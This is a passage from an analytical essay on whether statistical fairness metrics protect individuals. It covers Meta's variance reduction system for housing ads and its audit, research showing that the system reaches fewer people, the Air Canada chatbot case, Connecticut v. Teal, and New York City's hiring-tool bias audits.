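| Random sampling | Women made up 56.66% of the full synthetic audience, of Meta's samples and of Guidehouse's samples |
| Samples compared with the full audience | Meta's samples understated coverage at the 5% limit by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points |
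| Privacy noise | Average variance hardly changed, but one advertisement's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07% over 30 runs |
| Threshold for assigning race | Using 60% instead of 50% changed coverage by up to 2.3 points |
| Samples smaller than requested | On at least one day, about 0.07% of advertisements got less than 75% of the users requested |
| Missing impressions | For 1.67% of advertisements, the totals by sex and by race differed by more than 20%, for instance because Meta did not know a user's area |

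Guidehouse concluded that none of this affected Meta's compliance. When it counted every advertisement with a serious sampling or missing-data problem as a failure, coverage fell by at most 0.8 points and Meta still met all the targets.

The result for privacy noise shows that a metric can be accurate overall but unreliable for a single case. The advertisement whose variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07% had the same underlying impressions in every run, yet it could pass the 5% limit in one run and fail the 10% limit in another. Over thousands of advertisements, such errors largely cancel out, so coverage is fairly reliable. But a tenant trying to prove that a particular advertisement was discriminatory could not rely on its variance.

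Guidehouse's test for sample size is also weaker than it looks. It considered 385 users enough because, for a group that makes up half the audience, this gives a 95% margin of error of five percentage points:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 384.2.$$

A sample of 385 users has a margin of error of about five points, which is as large as the stricter variance limit. With that sample, an advertisement with a true variance of 7% by sex has about a 22% chance of appearing to meet the 5% limit. With the usual 6,000 users, the margin is 1.3 points and the chance is about 0.1%. Weighting users by how many advertisements they see makes both samples less precise. If a tenth of users see half of all the advertisements, a sample of 6,000 gives about as much information as 2,160 equally weighted users.

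This probably made little difference in practice, because only about 0.5% of advertisements had a sample of 385 or fewer on any day, and Meta exceeded every target by at least 3.4 points. The sampling had been worse in late 2023, when a fault often returned too few users. Meta found the fault while investigating the results of a synthetic test. In the weeks it examined, only 89.8% of samples had at least three-quarters of the number of users requested. By the summer of 2024, more than 99.9% did. The review therefore helped to improve the measurements, even though Guidehouse could not check Meta's records of who saw which advertisements.

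### Whether lower variance helped people

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people a chance to see housing advertisements, partly because the targets count impressions. For example, an advertisement might appear once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, so that each sex receives half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly divided, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the advertisement.

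The targets also allow a platform to "level down", which means reducing one group's access without increasing anyone else's. Suppose an audience is half men and half women, and an advertisement reaches 600 of the men and 400 of the women once each. Showing it to only 400 men would lower the variance from 10% to zero, but no more women would see it.

Coverage also gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet its target by applying the VRS mainly to small campaigns. Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of the impressions.

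The researchers present this as a loophole but do not show that Meta used it. In the 2024 figures, coverage was slightly higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how the very largest campaigns fared. Guidehouse could have checked this with the totals it already had by reporting the share of *impressions* that belonged to advertisements within the limit.

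To see what the VRS did in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of advertisements. The two advertisements in each pair had the same content, a $20 budget and similar audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. The researchers declared one as a housing advertisement, which switches the VRS on. The advertisements were actually for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements and might have rejected undeclared ones.

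The VRS reduced variance. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the VRS, but below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of the other 18 pairs. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the VRS. This makes the measured variance with the VRS low almost by definition, since those advertisements will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimates were also close to the makeup of the audience after Meta had matched the voter records to accounts, which supports them.

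Despite the improvement, advertisements with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. For the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement in four of six pairs: Black and White users in one of the pairs that measured race, and men and women in all three that measured sex.

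These were small campaigns in one state, and the two audiences in each pair may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Declaring that an advertisement is for housing also brings other restrictions, which could have contributed to the cost. The experiment still provides useful evidence because it measures how many people saw an advertisement, which the targets do not measure.

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative. They divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The researchers do not propose it as a finished solution. Advertisers often do not know their audience's race, and adding more characteristics would multiply the number of campaigns. If Meta divided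 the budget for advertisers, it would have to treat users differently by estimated race, which could raise further legal questions. But the result shows that reducing variance does not have to mean reaching fewer people.

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study, but it could say that the settlement required lower variance and that the VRS achieved it. Austin argued in 2023 that Meta could not wait for a consensus on fairness before acting. That is a good reason to adopt an imperfect metric, but it is also a reason to revise it when evidence of side effects appears.

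### After the end of court oversight

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened to the VRS when oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The rules for advertisers hardly changed. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's requirements for housing and similar advertisements and found two modified sentences and none added or removed.

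These rules govern the audience that an advertiser may choose, so they do not settle the question. For example, Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation generally requires such advertisements to include all genders and all ages from 18 up. The VRS affects which members of that audience see the advertisement, so Meta could switch off the VRS without changing any of these rules.

Job and credit advertisements give the best indication of what Meta does without binding targets, because it extended the VRS to them voluntarily in 2023. Imana and colleagues tested the hair-product advertisement under these labels too. About 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users when it was declared as a housing advertisement, compared with 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit advertisement and 60–65% without the VRS. The test covered only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that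 the same system worked much less well where no agreement specified the result.

Anyone with an advertising account could investigate whether the VRS still works for housing. Repeating all 36 pairs would cost $1,440, for 72 advertisements at $20 each. The researchers' published results from the period of court oversight would provide a baseline.

### Duties to one person

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows why a good average may not protect a company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as a page linked in the answer explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

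British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

The tribunal did not need to know how often the chatbot was right. Even if 9,999 other customers had received correct answers, Moffatt would still have received a false one and lost money by relying on it. A product team might consider a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 excellent, but over five million conversations it would produce 500 people with a possible claim.

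Even so, failure rates may still matter legally. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to have failed to take reasonable care, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken enough care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Another company might defend itself with evidence that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly. Such evidence would be less useful if the duty did not depend on care. For instance, if a chatbot makes a binding offer and the customer accepts it, the company generally owes what it promised. The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

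In discrimination law, the US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state required candidates for promotion to pass a written test, and about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed. It then promoted about 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all White candidates. The state argued that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates was a defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, because the law protected individual employees, and fair treatment of other members of their group did not make up for a discriminatory test.

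That case concerned employment, but its reasoning makes it harder to use coverage as a defence. A Black tenant who never saw a housing advertisement because of race is not helped by the low variance of 85.5% of other advertisements. Statistics are still important evidence, especially for claims of disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but said that a statistical disparity is not enough without a policy that causes it. Variance alone can therefore neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. A counterfactual test comes closer to the individual question because it examines whether the same user would have received something different with another name or sex.

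In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order makes another federal case like the one against Meta less likely, so lawsuits by individuals and private groups matter more.

### New York's ratio without a pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If White men have the highest rate, at 30%, and the tool selects 21% of Black women, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.70.

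The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but not as proof of discrimination. New York's law therefore avoids implying that a particular ratio makes a tool lawful. It gives applicants and regulators evidence they can use under other laws.

The ratio can also show disparities that are not apparent from the variance. In the earlier example, where the variance was 9%, African Americans received 9/15, or 0.60, of their eligible share, and White users received 63/55, or 1.15. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of 0.52. The advertisement would meet Meta's 10% limit, but its ratio would be far below the federal warning level.

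But audit reports help only if employers publish them. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, outsiders often cannot tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law or does not use such a tool. Meta's settlement avoided this problem by naming the company, requiring regular reports and giving a court the power to resolve disputes.

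### Testing a metric before it becomes law

Regulators could test whether a metric protects people before writing it into a law or a settlement. For housing advertisements, a platform could randomly assign whole cities to different delivery systems. One might reduce variance in impressions, another variance in the number of people reached, and a third might divide each budget among groups. Assigning cities instead of individual advertisements matters because people looking for a home see advertisements from many landlords.

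An independent auditor would then measure whether each person saw any housing advertisement that month, how many different homes they saw, and whether they contacted a landlord. If 1% of one group and 0.8% of another contacted a landlord, the auditor would need about 35,000 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need more than that in practice because people in the same city tend to have similar experiences, but the number would still be small for a platform of Meta's size.

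The variance metric would pass this test if cities with lower variance also had smaller gaps between groups in the homes people saw and the landlords they contacted, without a loss for any group. A legislature could then create a presumption that a company's delivery was lawful if it met the target, which an individual could rebut with evidence about their own case. If variance fell but the gaps stayed the same or everyone saw fewer homes, regulators would need a different target.

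The same approach would work for a chatbot that answers refund questions. Before accepting an accuracy score as evidence of compliance, a regulator could follow a random sample of customers and compare what the chatbot told them with what the company later paid. If higher-scoring versions did not reduce the number of customers who lost money, the score would be measuring the wrong thing.
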